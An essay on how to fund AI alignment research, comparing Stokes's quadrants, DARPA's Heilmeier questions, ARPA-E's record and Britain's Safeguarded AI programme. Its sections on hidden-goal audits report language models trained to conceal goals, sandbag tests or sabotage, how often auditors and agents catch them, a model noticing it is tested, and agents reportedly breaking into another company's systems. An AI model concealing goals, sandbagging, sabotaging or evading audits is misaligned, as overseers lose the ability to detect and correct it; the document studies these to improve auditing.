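This seems like good advice, but the claim about faster innovation is a guess based on an analogy with innovation economics, where nobody has yet shown that use-inspired grants do better. The labels also oversimplify the disagreement. Gao has a use in mind, and Nanda's team wants to understand its models, so both could already claim to be in Pasteur's quadrant. They disagree about how soon, and how often, researchers should have to prove that their work is useful.

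Bush's fear that applied work drives out pure work has come back too. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when researchers pursue understanding and a safety metric together, the metric tends to become the only visible measure of progress. Interpretability work takes extra effort because it looks inside a model, and reviewers then judge it against methods that skip this step. The research that meets their standard survives, whether or not it taught anyone anything. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) accepts the pragmatic idea that an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control a model, but warns that researchers can claim success on easy proxies and avoid the harder question of whether their findings generalise. A team could guard against some of this by reporting what it learned about the model separately from how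 much the metric moved.

### Safety cases as the practical use

Other researchers have proposed a specific use for basic AI safety research, which is to support the safety case that a developer may one day have to make for a highly capable system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Their model is nuclear power, where US rules require the designers of a new reactor to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Official guidance covers how to trace the sequences of failures that could cause such damage, which approximations designers may use, and how to account for uncertainty.

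Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk because they understand its physics. The proposers compare auditing AI systems today to estimating that risk without any nuclear physics. They admit that nobody can currently make a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI systems. The point of aiming for a robust one is that basic researchers could use its gaps to decide what to work on. A case that has to hold in many settings requires general theory, and one that has to cover rare disasters requires a search for failures that nobody has thought of. Researchers would also have to state the case's assumptions explicitly if regulators wanted to know how much the conclusion depends on them.

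The proposers also expect safety cases to help people with little in common cooperate. In the Second World War, physicists and radio engineers built transmitters together, although the physicists saw them as an application of theory and the engineers saw them as a design problem. A safety case could likewise give a theorist open questions, an applied scientist something to build, and a regulator a basis for rules.

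A developer might argue that its model has no hidden goal because auditors looked for one and found nothing. That argument is weak unless someone knows how often auditors miss hidden goals that exist. Researchers can measure this on models in which they planted a goal, but a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident during training. The developer's argument therefore depends on a basic research question, which is whether the two kinds of goal look alike inside a network.

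But a hypothetical use guides research less well than a real one. The producers Pasteur helped had spoiled vats and could tell whether his cure worked. Nobody can yet see a safety case for an advanced system succeed or fail, and the proposers left the details of the cases for later work. They accept that some projects will drift away from any use, and think failures would still be informative. With that much latitude, a theorist could connect almost any project to some imaginable safety case. The proposal would be stronger if it required researchers to name, for each project, the step in an argument that lacks evidence, as in the example about hidden goals.

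### Five projects in the quadrants

Several alignment projects could go in more than one cell even when we sort them by what we would learn and who needs the answer, instead of by motive.

Gao's circuit work belongs in Bohr's quadrant, pure basic research. If it succeeds, we learn how a small, specially built network carries out simple tasks, and no developer or auditor is currently waiting for that result. Gao would probably object that he does the work to catch a scheming model, which would put it in Pasteur's quadrant by Stokes's own definition. I would still classify by the project rather than the researcher's motive. Nearly everyone in alignment has a distant use in mind, so classifying by motive would put almost the whole field in one quadrant and wouldn't help anyone choose between projects.

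A study by Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando belongs in Pasteur's quadrant because it began with a practical problem and produced a general finding about how models work. They were using autoencoders to investigate why language models make up facts, and came across entries that were active when a model recognised a person or thing it knew facts about. Steering with these entries could make the model invent an answer where it would have said "I don't know", or the reverse. Google DeepMind, whose researchers supervised the project, thinks it mattered more as evidence that autoencoders can turn up unexpected things. Someone who agrees might call it research on a tool and place it closer to Edison's quadrant.

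Hidden-goal audits are harder to place. In one, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a secret goal and asked other researchers, who did not know the goal, to find it. This seems to belong in Pasteur's quadrant, because it tests whether people can understand a model's aims from the available evidence, which anyone who audits models needs to know. But the researchers could search a dataset that included some of the suspicious training documents, and some of their solutions amounted to a clever text search. That technique would be useful to auditors but would teach us little about networks, so a sceptic could fairly put the project in Edison's quadrant.

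The cell that Stokes left unnamed has an example too. Nanda's team read many transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, looking for odd behaviour. They found signs that the model sometimes noticed it was being tested, and something strange that resembled frustration. This work is close to the bird-watcher's record of markings, since it neither explains the behaviour nor fixes it. The team would say that it had uses in mind, such as catching odd behaviour in future models, and that the work went much less well before it had chosen a target. By that account, the project is early-stage applied research.

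The steering of Sonnet 4.5 looks like applied research of Edison's kind. It repaired a broken test, and the researchers stopped well short of explaining how the model notices that it is being tested. Yet Lindsey told Google DeepMind that the project began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use. His team finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the work, and it spent a month or two on another project with no clear goal before finding anything. Nanda's team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack. A funder would probably have classed the steering project as curiosity-driven at the start, but would have called it applied after seeing only the result.

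## What do the Heilmeier questions reveal about an alignment proposal?

A funder cannot decide whether to pay for a project from its place in Stokes's quadrants alone. DARPA has a more direct method. According to its *Heilmeier Catechism*, the agency asks eight questions about every proposed research programme. DARPA publishes only the questions, so the right-hand column below gives the most obvious weakness a poor answer to each would reveal.

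| DARPA's question | Weakness behind a poor answer |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do? Articulate your objectives using absolutely no jargon. | The proposer has a topic or a favourite method, but no result in mind |
| How is it done today, and what are the limits of current practice? | Existing methods already work, or the proposer has not checked |
| What is new in your approach and why do you think it will be successful? | The idea repeats something that failed, or is new but has nothing else going for it |
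| Who cares? If you are successful, what difference will it make? | Nobody would act differently if they had the result |
| What are the risks? | The proposer has not thought about how the work could fail |
| How much will it cost? | The budget does not match the ambition |
| How long will it take? | The work has no natural end, or would finish too late to matter |
| What are the mid-term and final "exams" to check for success? | Nobody could tell success from failure |

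George Heilmeier ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977. In the 1960s the agency had mostly funded talented people and given them a lot of freedom, but Congress later demanded that military research have an obvious military purpose. Heilmeier followed this stricter policy and emphasised go/no-go milestones, according to *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018). He pressed the university AI laboratories, which had grown under the earlier funding, to explain what their research would do for the armed forces.

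The wording of Heilmeier's questions has varied. Murray Wiki's *Heilmeier Catechism*, a page on a Caltech website, lists seven, with cost and time combined in one question, and describes them only as reputedly his.

### A proposal to find hidden goals

Suppose a team wants funding to develop methods for detecting whether a language model is hiding a goal from its developers. This description answers the first Heilmeier question, "What are you trying to do?"

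Developers currently look for such goals mostly by talking to the model. Anthropic, for example, has an automated agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a new model, and a researcher then reads the worrying ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) notes that audits take a lot of researchers' time and that nobody can tell what an audit has missed.

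The proposal's new idea is to have auditors practise on models with planted goals, so that someone who knows the goals can score the auditors' answers. Auditors have found planted goals before, which gives some reason to expect success.

The question "who cares?" also has a good answer. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to write research code and to help assess new models, so a Claude model trying to sabotage the company could make the next one less safe. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's report on this risk cites the company's own audits as evidence that current models are unlikely to do this. If the audits can't find saboteurs, that evidence is weak. Anthropic therefore needs the result now, whereas safety cases about far more advanced systems have no such immediate use.

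Cost and time are fairly easy to estimate for a single audit. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four auditors 160 person-hours and then another 80, about six working weeks for one person. That total excludes preparing the models. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that auditors can sometimes make up for limited access to a model with more data or computing power, but how much more they need depends on the task. For detecting lies, access to one of the model's internal layers helped a lot, and access to more layers added little.

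Real audits may have less access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues point out that the researchers could not query the main model involved. Nobody knows how many audits or years it would take before developers could trust the method.

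The proposed method could raise false alarms about harmless models or miss goals in dangerous ones. Planted goals may also be easier to find than accidental ones, a problem that came up in the discussion of safety cases. Whether a funder should worry about this depends on the proposal's exams.

### The 2025 audit as a final exam

Later hidden-goal audits followed the pattern of one that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to seek high scores from the reward model, a separate system that scores answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the goal. The team that failed had only API access, so it could message the model and read its replies but not look inside. Goyal and colleagues contrast it with a successful team that had the training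 data and the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the network.

This is a good final exam because it had a known right answer and the auditors could fail, but it is very small. Only one team worked without access to the weights, so its failure may have had as much to do with that team as with its lack of access. Auditors also cannot take the exam twice, because they would already know the answer.

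AI agents can repeat the audit, since each new copy starts without knowing the answer. Anthropic had an agent attempt the same audit, and it found the goal 13 percent of the time under realistic conditions. When many agents worked in parallel and another process pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic also used this audit while developing them.

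Later audits changed both the hidden behaviour and how hard somebody had tried to hide it.

| Audit | What the auditors had to find | How well hidden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | One model's secret goal | Trained to conceal it | Three of four teams succeeded |
| Taylor and colleagues | Which of five models were sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on tests than they could) | Built by a team trying to fool the auditors | One model of five classified correctly, then two of five |
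| Treutlein and colleagues | Which of five models were saboteurs | Not trained to hide | All five correct within two hours |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The hidden behaviour in each of 56 models | Trained not to confess | AI agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs by chatting, and 58.0% with the best tool |

The spread in these results probably reflects the difficulty of the exams more than the skill of the auditors. Taylor and colleagues had one team build the models and another audit them, and the builders wanted the auditors to lose. At first the auditors missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones, a worse result than they could expect from tossing a coin.

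In the second phase they could also train the models. Training on a single correct worked answer restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

Treutlein and colleagues got a perfect score against three saboteurs that made no effort to hide. Even then, the automated agent working alone flagged only one, and a researcher caught the other two by reading some of the most suspicious of about 2,100 transcripts. A proposer who sets the exam can therefore largely determine the score, so a funder should insist that someone else set it.

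A mid-term exam can also mislead if it tests a tool only on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues first tested auditing tools this way, checking whether each tool's output contained useful hints about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well did not help the agent find the behaviour. The agent sometimes ignored the tool, followed false leads, or saw the right evidence and drew no conclusion from it. In one model trained to cheat on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

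In the same study, the three best tools used only text, with a helper model writing many varied prompts, which complicates the lesson about access. Tools that examined the model's internals helped a little on the easiest models, but on those trained hardest against confessing they did slightly worse on average than plain chat. The results may differ from those in 2025 because the human auditors could also search the training data, which none of these tools did.

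The most serious doubt is whether any of these exams resembles the real problem. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

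How easily interpretability tools found the quirk still depended strongly on how the model had acquired it. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into a normal stage of training, which is closer to how a quirk might arise by accident. These models are tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones. But the result suggests that the usual way of planting a behaviour, a short burst of extra training at the end, can make the exam too easy. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests tools in much the same way, also treats it as unclear whether the results apply to behaviours that arise naturally.

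The proposal has clear exams, but they test for planted goals, which are only a proxy for goals that arise by accident. I would still fund it if part of the money went toward making the exams more realistic.

### A proposal for a theory of goals

Suppose a mathematician proposes to define what it means for a system to have a goal and to prove under what conditions training produces one.

Some of the answers are good. The objective is easy to state, although the proposer can't define "goal" precisely yet, because defining it is part of the proposed work. The limits of current practice are also clear, since auditors look for hidden goals without agreeing on what a goal is. If the theory worked, auditors could use it to determine whether planted goals resemble accidental ones. The project would also be cheap, because the main costs are a few salaries.

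The mathematician would have more trouble explaining why the approach will succeed. An engineer can show a prototype, but a theorist may have only a few partial results and a sense that the right concepts are close. The main risk is that the theorems will hold for idealised systems but not for any network that people train. This risk also makes it hard to set a final exam, because a correct proof would not be enough to show success. Nobody can say how long the work will take.

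The missing date should not count against the proposal. Ronald Rivest could not have promised the NSF an encryption method by a certain year, and a rule requiring such promises would have excluded his grant or encouraged him to make up a date. The question is flawed in this case, or at least should not require a precise answer.

It is more worrying if the mathematician cannot name any mid-term exam, because a theory of how networks acquire goals ought to predict something before it is finished. Szablewski and colleagues have released their models, and the effects of the different training methods varied irregularly from quirk to quirk. One real test of the theory would be to predict which quirks will be hardest to find in a new set of models. If the mathematician thinks nothing observable in the next two years would make the theory look more or less promising, a funder cannot tell slow progress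 from no progress, and I would count that against the proposal.

Even a theory with a good mid-term exam may be better suited to a funder that doesn't follow the ARPA model. Azoulay and colleagues argue that the model needs measurable targets, with smaller ones along the way. They doubt it would suit the NIH's effort to revolutionise our understanding of the brain, because nobody has a practical way to measure that understanding. The same is true of how well researchers understand goals.

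They don't conclude that such work is a waste of money. They cite a comparison in which scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who can choose and change their own research directions, published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified NIH-funded scientists whose projects had aims set in advance. The mathematician might do better with a funder like Howard Hughes.

### Criticisms and replies

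The theory example illustrates the main criticism of the Heilmeier questions, that they favour results a proposer can foresee. Some people who have used the questions see this problem too. The Learning Agency's *Does The Heilmeier Catechism Need A 2.0?* collects the views of people who have worked at ARPA-style agencies. One of them, the former DARPA programme manager Christian Macedonia, wants to add a question about whether a programme should be exempt from the others, and why.

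Critics can also say that the questions' ban on jargon favours people who write well. The ban makes it easier for an outsider to spot an empty idea, but a good writer can make a weak test of success sound strict. This seems plausible, though there is no good evidence on how often it changes a decision.

Defenders reply that the questions are a starting point. Bob Douglass, another former DARPA programme manager, calls them a first filter, after which managers consider matters specific to their field. Joshua Elliott, who also managed DARPA programmes, values them for making people edit their own ideas. An answer can also be a range or a first test. "Between two and ten years, and we will know in six months whether the simplest case works" is more honest than a single date and gives a funder something to check.

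Another reply is that the questions are meant for judging programmes, not every project within them. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* describes them as the starting point for each programme. The theory of goals could therefore be one risky project in a programme on finding hidden goals, and the programme as a whole would still have an exam. This is a good reply where funders use the questions that way. But the questions have spread beyond that use, and Murray Wiki presents them as a guide to what a proposal should contain. The reply does little to help an applicant who has to answer all eight for a single project.

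Other agencies have added questions, two of which seem useful for alignment. Jason Matheny, as director of IARPA, the equivalent agency for US intelligence, asked how people might misuse or misperceive a programme and how to prevent that. DARPA's question about risks is general, and an alignment proposer could easily take it to mean only the risk of failure, and not the risk of making AI systems more capable. John Garofolo, who worked at IARPA and then at the US standards agency NIST, added a question about what would happen if nobody pursued the idea. The answer would help a funder recognise research that AI companies are likely to do anyway.

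No study seems to compare proposals chosen with the Heilmeier questions to proposals chosen without them. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) uses them as one of several guides for sorting research ideas into types, but it does not test whether using them leads to better choices. Outsiders have had little chance to check DARPA's decisions. In 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academic researchers who had ever received access to its internal archives. A funder could test the questions by requiring answers from a random half of its applicants, though it would have to wait years to see which half did better.

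## How does the ARPA model work, and what has it achieved?

The Heilmeier questions help a funder judge a research programme, but someone still has to devise it, pick the teams and decide what to do when a team falls behind. Under the ARPA model, one person does nearly all of this for a few years and then leaves. At most science agencies, committees, outside reviewers and the scientists themselves share the work.

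The US Defense Department founded ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, and later renamed it DARPA. Sixty years after its founding, the agency was spending about $3 billion a year through roughly 100 programme managers, and historians had given it some of the credit for the internet and the personal computer. Homeland Security set up its own version of the agency, HSARPA, in 2002, the intelligence agencies followed with IARPA, and the Energy Department's ARPA-E received its first money in 2009. DARPA lets few outsiders see its records, so most of the data on how well the model works come from ARPA-E.

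Azoulay and colleagues identified four elements that DARPA and ARPA-E share: a flexible organisation, programmes that managers design themselves, managers' discretion over which projects to fund, and active management of the funded projects. All four researchers had worked on the 2017 review of ARPA-E by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, two as committee members and two as consultants.

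### One programme from idea to milestones

A power grid that relies on wind and sunlight needs to store electricity for when both run out. In 2010, ARPA-E started GRIDS, a programme to fund new kinds of grid storage.

A new programme manager at ARPA-E usually has a three-year term and may spend up to half of it deciding what to fund. The manager looks for "white space", meaning a need that no other funder is meeting, by talking to researchers and companies and bringing them together. The manager then pitches a programme to the agency's leaders, who either accept it or tell the manager to keep exploring. The leaders steer mostly through hiring. If they want a programme on geothermal power, they hire somebody who knows geology and hope that person proposes one. GRIDS must have come together faster, because the agency was so new.

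Energy storage was a plausible white space. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) found that 6 percent of young American clean-technology firms worked on storage in 2010, while a fifth worked on solar panels. ARPA-E gave nine of its 25 start-up awards that year to storage firms and one to a solar firm. The Energy Department's older office for renewables, which plans from roadmaps of existing technologies, funded eight solar start-ups.

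The GRIDS manager also needed a target, so to qualify for money, applicants had to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour of storage, far below what storage cost then. At that price, a battery that holds 10 kilowatt-hours, roughly a third of what an American home uses in a day, would cost $1,000. The target ruled out ideas that could never become cheap enough to matter, but let teams with quite different technologies compete for the same money.

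ARPA-E invited proposals for GRIDS and two other programmes in March 2010 and announced the winners in July, dividing $92 million among 42 projects. An agency needs unusual freedom to move this fast. ARPA-E's director reports directly to the Secretary of Energy, and the agency can hire outside normal civil service rules and write its own contracts when standard grants don't fit. DARPA has similar powers and can get millions of dollars to a researcher almost overnight.

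After the award, each project gets technical milestones based on the programme's target. A battery team, for example, might have a year to show that its cell survives a certain number of charges. Teams report and managers comment every quarter, and managers often change the milestones, budget or deadline. Managers expanded budgets and timelines more often than they cut them. Projects with good ratings tended to get more money, and those that missed major milestones were far more likely to lose their funding altogether.

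This takes away freedom that university scientists value. Azoulay and colleagues argue that exploration continues despite this, but that the manager does most of it, by choosing the problem and backing several risky approaches to it. They also suspect that the four elements work only together. For example, a manager who can fund unusual projects but cannot cancel them will leave many bad ones running. Nobody had tested this when they wrote.

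The $100 figure outlasted the programme and became the industry's usual benchmark. By 2017, Eos Energy Storage was advertising battery systems below that price. This is decent evidence that a funder can focus a field by choosing a good numerical target, but the target alone is not enough to establish how much of the later fall in costs came from GRIDS.

### Letting one person choose

Most funders, like the NIH, choose projects by reviewers' average scores. DARPA's managers can skip outside review. ARPA-E, which faces more political scrutiny, collects outside reviews but lets its managers overrule them.

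Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used ARPA-E's internal records to measure how often the agency funded projects that average review scores would have ruled out. For each programme, they worked out where the cut-off would have fallen if ARPA-E had followed those scores. In one programme, more than half of the 22 winners fell below it. Across all programmes from 2009 to 2015, about half of the funded projects did. A conventional agency with the same applicants and budget would therefore have backed a very different set of projects.

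The managers tended to pick proposals on which the experts disagreed, and seemed to like those that reviewers described as "creative". Averaging reviewers' scores works against proposals that divide them. If two reviewers give a proposal 5 out of 5 and two give it 1, it averages 3 and ranks below one that everybody rates 3.5. The divisive proposal may well be the better bet for an agency that wants a few enormous successes and can tolerate many failures.

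Goldstein and Kearney found that these choices did not significantly hurt projects' short-term performance. This is only modestly reassuring, because NIH grants ranked near the cut-off also did about equally well whatever their exact rank. Overruling reviewers may do little harm because reviewers can't distinguish well between proposals in that range. The main argument for discretion is that it finds rare breakthroughs, which short-term measures cannot test. The paper also discloses a possible conflict of interest, since Kearney invests through The Engine Ventures, a firm that supports some companies with ARPA-E funding.

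ARPA managers also have discretion in building teams. When ARPA was planning the ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet, its manager Robert Taylor passed over the large contractor Raytheon and assembled a team that included the smaller firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, because he thought they would be a better cultural fit. It turned out to be an excellent choice, but a manager could also cite cultural fit to justify favoring friends.

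Managers face few formal checks, and most leave before anyone knows whether their programmes worked. A failed programme does not necessarily hurt a manager's next job. Managers are held accountable mainly by reputation, since researchers remember who ran a programme well and a good term can lead to a senior post. Managers also need researchers to share unpublished ideas while a programme is taking shape, and researchers will stop if an agency is careless with those ideas.

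### What ARPA-E's money produced

ARPA-E aims to transform the energy industry, which takes decades, so studies of it measure earlier results such as patents and papers. *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy* (Goldstein and Narayanamurti, 2018) compared nearly 4,000 awards that the department made from 2010 to 2015. The odds that an award led to both a patent and a scientific paper were at least five times higher at ARPA-E than for similar awards elsewhere in the department. (If 4 percent of ordinary awards did this, five times the odds would mean about 17 percent.) ARPA-E's awards produced more patents without producing fewer papers. This is evidence, at least in energy, against the fear that strict management squeezes out science, but patents and papers don't show whether the awards will make electricity cheaper.

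The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) covered the agency's first six years. About half of the projects had led to a peer-reviewed paper, 13 percent had led to a patent, and a quarter had attracted further funding. The review committee presented these results as signs of progress, but could not compare them with what the same money would have done elsewhere because the data did not exist. It also warned that the right kind of organisation does not guarantee success.

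Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues came closest to such a comparison. They compared the 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with 1,262 other American clean-technology start-ups of similar age. Some of the others had applied to ARPA-E and been rejected despite the agency's encouragement, and some had won money from the Energy Department's renewables office.

| | What happened to the ARPA-E start-ups after 2010 |
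|---|---|
| Patents, 2011 to 2014 | About twice as many as similar start-ups (plausible range 1.5 to 3.2 times) |
| Venture capital, to 2017 | No clear difference from similar start-ups (plausible range 0.7 to 5.1 times as much) |
| Sold or listed on a stock exchange | No clear difference |
| Still in business in 2019, or sold or listed | No clear difference |

The patent result seems solid within limits. Goldstein and colleagues controlled for each firm's age, field, earlier patents and earlier investment. Rejected applicants patented no more than other firms, so the result isn't just due to inventive companies applying. Firms funded by the renewables office didn't patent more either, so public money alone doesn't explain it. But ARPA-E's managers may be good at spotting companies that are about to invent something and might have done so without the grant. The researchers could not rule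 this out. Doing so would require a funder to award some of its grants by lottery.

The study's finding of "no clear difference" in business results is inconclusive, because with 25 companies the data fit anything from a modest disadvantage in raising money to a very large advantage. It conflicts with an earlier report by the think tank ITIF (2017), which found that ARPA-E firms raised more private capital than other clean-energy start-ups. Part of the explanation may be that ARPA-E picked firms that investors already liked. Before their awards, 56 percent of its start-ups had venture capital, compared with 18 percent of rejected applicants.

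By August 2026, when ARPA-E's second full evaluation came out, the agency had spent more than $4.2 billion on over 1,700 projects, which had produced at least 173 companies, according to Hiar (2026) in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. Private investors had added $15.2 billion. All of it went to nearly 270 projects, according to ARPA-E's director, Prochaska (2026), in *Unlocking the next source of US energy dominance*, so about five in six projects had attracted none. An agency that makes risky bets would expect this, but it also means that the fortunes of a few companies could change the overall results.

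*ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) reports the committee's finding that companies with ARPA-E awards gained more patents and follow-on funding than companies that applied and lost. But in the 2020 study, rejected applicants raised about a tenth as much venture capital as similar start-ups that had never applied, so ARPA-E's companies could easily beat them and still be no better than average. The agency's defenders can answer that rejected applicants are a fairer comparison, because people who apply to ARPA-E have riskier and more expensive plans than most founders. If so, helping them catch up with other start-ups is a real achievement. Neither study shows which interpretation is right.

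The evaluation wasn't wholly independent. The Energy Department sponsored it, and the National Academies (2026) disclosed that two committee members had conflicts of interest, one through an investment firm and the other because she supervised people with ARPA-E funding. The committee still criticised ARPA-E for drifting towards hiring people late in their careers and from national laboratories, and found that a large majority of its managers had never worked at a start-up. This is a serious concern for an agency that depends on its managers' judgement. The committee also wanted ARPA-E to publish more about what it learned from projects that missed their milestones.

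Good engineering may still not reach the market. Grist reported that Natron Energy, which developed sodium-ion batteries with an ARPA-E grant, announced a $1.4 billion factory in 2024 but failed to find investors for it and closed in 2025. Grist partly blames Donald Trump's re-election, which it says made investors less keen on electric vehicles. The committee wants Congress to raise the annual budget of SCALEUP, an ARPA-E programme that helps earlier grant winners grow, from about $40 million to $120 million.

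### DARPA's changes of style

DARPA's management has changed several times, so people who want to copy it have to decide which version to copy. Heilmeier's go/no-go milestones replaced the looser style of the 1960s, when managers could carry unspent money over into the next year. In the 1990s, the agency moved back towards early-stage research and backing talented people. Tony Tether, who ran it from 2001, brought back the strict milestones and ended projects that missed them. The share of its money that went to university researchers fell by half under him, though the total budget did not change. The defence analyst Richard Van Atta told Congress that "there is not and should not be a singular answer" on what DARPA is.

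This makes DARPA's famous successes weak evidence for any particular rule. The ARPANET came out of the 1960s, when management was loose, so it is not evidence for go/no-go milestones. It also doesn't show that milestones are harmful, because each change in management style came with changes in politics and in the kind of work the agency did. ARPA-E inherited the stricter style. Its statute, reprinted by Justia, makes the director responsible for judging programmes by technical milestones, although in practice managers soften this by rewriting the milestones.

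DARPA's largest planned attempt to achieve artificial intelligence was the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. It aimed to advance chips, computer designs and AI software together until they could be combined into machines that could think. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, the two academics with access to DARPA's archives, credit the initiative with real technical successes in their history of it, but it never achieved machine intelligence. The goal of a thinking machine gave many separate projects a common purpose but did little to help coordinate them. It also gave managers no numerical target comparable to $100 per kilowatt-hour.

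HSARPA was supposed to find technology for the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the border agencies. People who study the ARPA model usually consider HSARPA a failure, and often blame its lack of independence from the Department of Homeland Security. If they are right, a new agency needs more than the ARPA name and ARPA-style managers to succeed. But this judgement is based on experience. As of 2018, ARPA-E was the only ARPA agency whose internal data had been analysed in a published statistical study.

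### Three conditions for using the model

Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model suits a field only if the field has a mission with measurable goals, a technology at an early stage, and obstacles that keep good ideas from reaching users.

The mission comes first because managers plan backward from it. This is goal-directed planning. The economist David Mowery argued that DARPA also depends on having a single customer, the military. Azoulay and colleagues disagree, because the armed forces now buy only a small share of the world's computers and chips, yet DARPA still influences both. They think the clear mission matters more.

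But a mission that everyone understands can still be unsuitable for the ARPA model. The NIH's BRAIN Initiative, for example, aims to understand the brain. Because nobody can measure that understanding, a manager cannot set a milestone halfway to the goal or tell which of two teams is closer. An ARPA-style programme might do very well with targets for tools instead, such as recording from a million brain cells at once, but a laboratory could meet such a target and understand the brain no better than before. Alignment raises a similar problem, since people can measure many things about a model without knowing how far it is from being aligned.

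For the second condition, Azoulay and colleagues use the technology S-curve, an idea from the management writer Richard Foster. The curve plots a technology's performance against the effort put into it, and it often looks like a stretched S. Early on, a lot of work brings little improvement. Then progress becomes steep, and eventually it levels off as the technology nears its limits. A breakthrough starts a new curve. The ARPA model suits the bottom of a curve, where the technology exists but few people have explored it and it could still improve a great deal. Near the top, ordinary engineering can make the remaining improvements, so a manager who likes risk isn't needed.

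This is difficult to use as a test in advance, because a new technology that improves slowly looks the same as one that will never work. Managers have to guess which it is, and the power to cancel projects limits the damage from a wrong guess. A curve that has matured is easier to recognize. In 2026, the National Academies committee advised ARPA-E to move away from renewables and electric vehicles towards harder problems, such as nuclear fusion and storing summer electricity until winter.

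The third condition explains why a government should pay for work so close to a product. In medicine, a small company can take a drug through early trials and then sell itself to a large one, so private investors will back it. An energy start-up needs a lot of money to build its first plant and must immediately compete with established companies selling the same electricity or fuel. In defence, secrecy rules may stop a firm from selling its invention to other buyers. An ARPA-style agency can help a technology past the early obstacles, but if the later ones remain, the technology may never be manufactured.

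The three conditions exclude a lot of science. Goldstein made the same point in 2020, when the University of Cambridge announced the start-up study, and said there was no evidence that the model would work well as a general science fund.

They also explain why Azoulay and colleagues put the model in Edison's quadrant, with applied research, even though ARPA agencies fund plenty of science. The classification follows the funder's aim, which is to produce a technology. A project may move into Pasteur's quadrant if the team has to discover something new about nature on the way, but that understanding is not the programme's goal. Judged by their results, many ARPA-E projects look more like Pasteur's work, since they produce papers and patents together unusually often. The funder's aim still matters when money is short. A manager with a cost target has good reason to end an interesting line of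 research that will not make the battery cheaper, whereas a funder of use-inspired basic research might let it continue.

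## What happened when ARPA-style programmes took on AI safety?

Britain and the United States have both tried to run AI safety research on something like the ARPA model. The British programme is the more useful case because it began in 2024 and had to change its plan within two years. The American programme, AI Forge, began in June 2026, so its design can be assessed but it has no results yet.

### The original plan for Safeguarded AI

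Britain set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) as its version of DARPA. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who has spent five years working out how mathematics could guarantee that AI is reliable.

Each ARIA programme has a thesis, a document that sets out what the director is betting on. The first thesis for Safeguarded AI, from early 2024, proposed letting powerful AI systems do important jobs without anyone having to trust them.

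Suppose an AI system will run part of a power grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, which is a precise statement of what must not happen. The specification might limit how much the system can raise the chance of a blackout compared with doing nothing. The AI system must then produce a plan and a proof that the plan meets the specification. A separate program, the gatekeeper, checks the proof and blocks any plan that lacks a valid one. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so the gatekeeper can be simple enough for people to trust even if nobody understands the AI system that wrote the proof.

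The guarantee is only as reliable as the model and the specification. If the engineers forget that storms bring down power lines, there may still be a blackout even though the proof is valid.

The programme had three technical areas. Researchers in the first would build tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs. Those in the second would train AI systems to use the tools, and those in the third would try out the results in industry. One industrial team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

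After taking over as director, Ammann wrote a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in which she recalls that the plan also had a political aim. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade people that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

### How ARIA stopped an £18 million competition

ARIA had set aside £18 million, about 30 percent of the budget, for the machine learning in the second area. By November 2025, it was running a competition to choose who would do the work, and applications were due soon. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains how the competition ended.

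The last four or five leading AI models had each been more capable than he had expected at that date. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, were also above expectations. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities the programme needed, whether or not ARIA paid for them, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than before.

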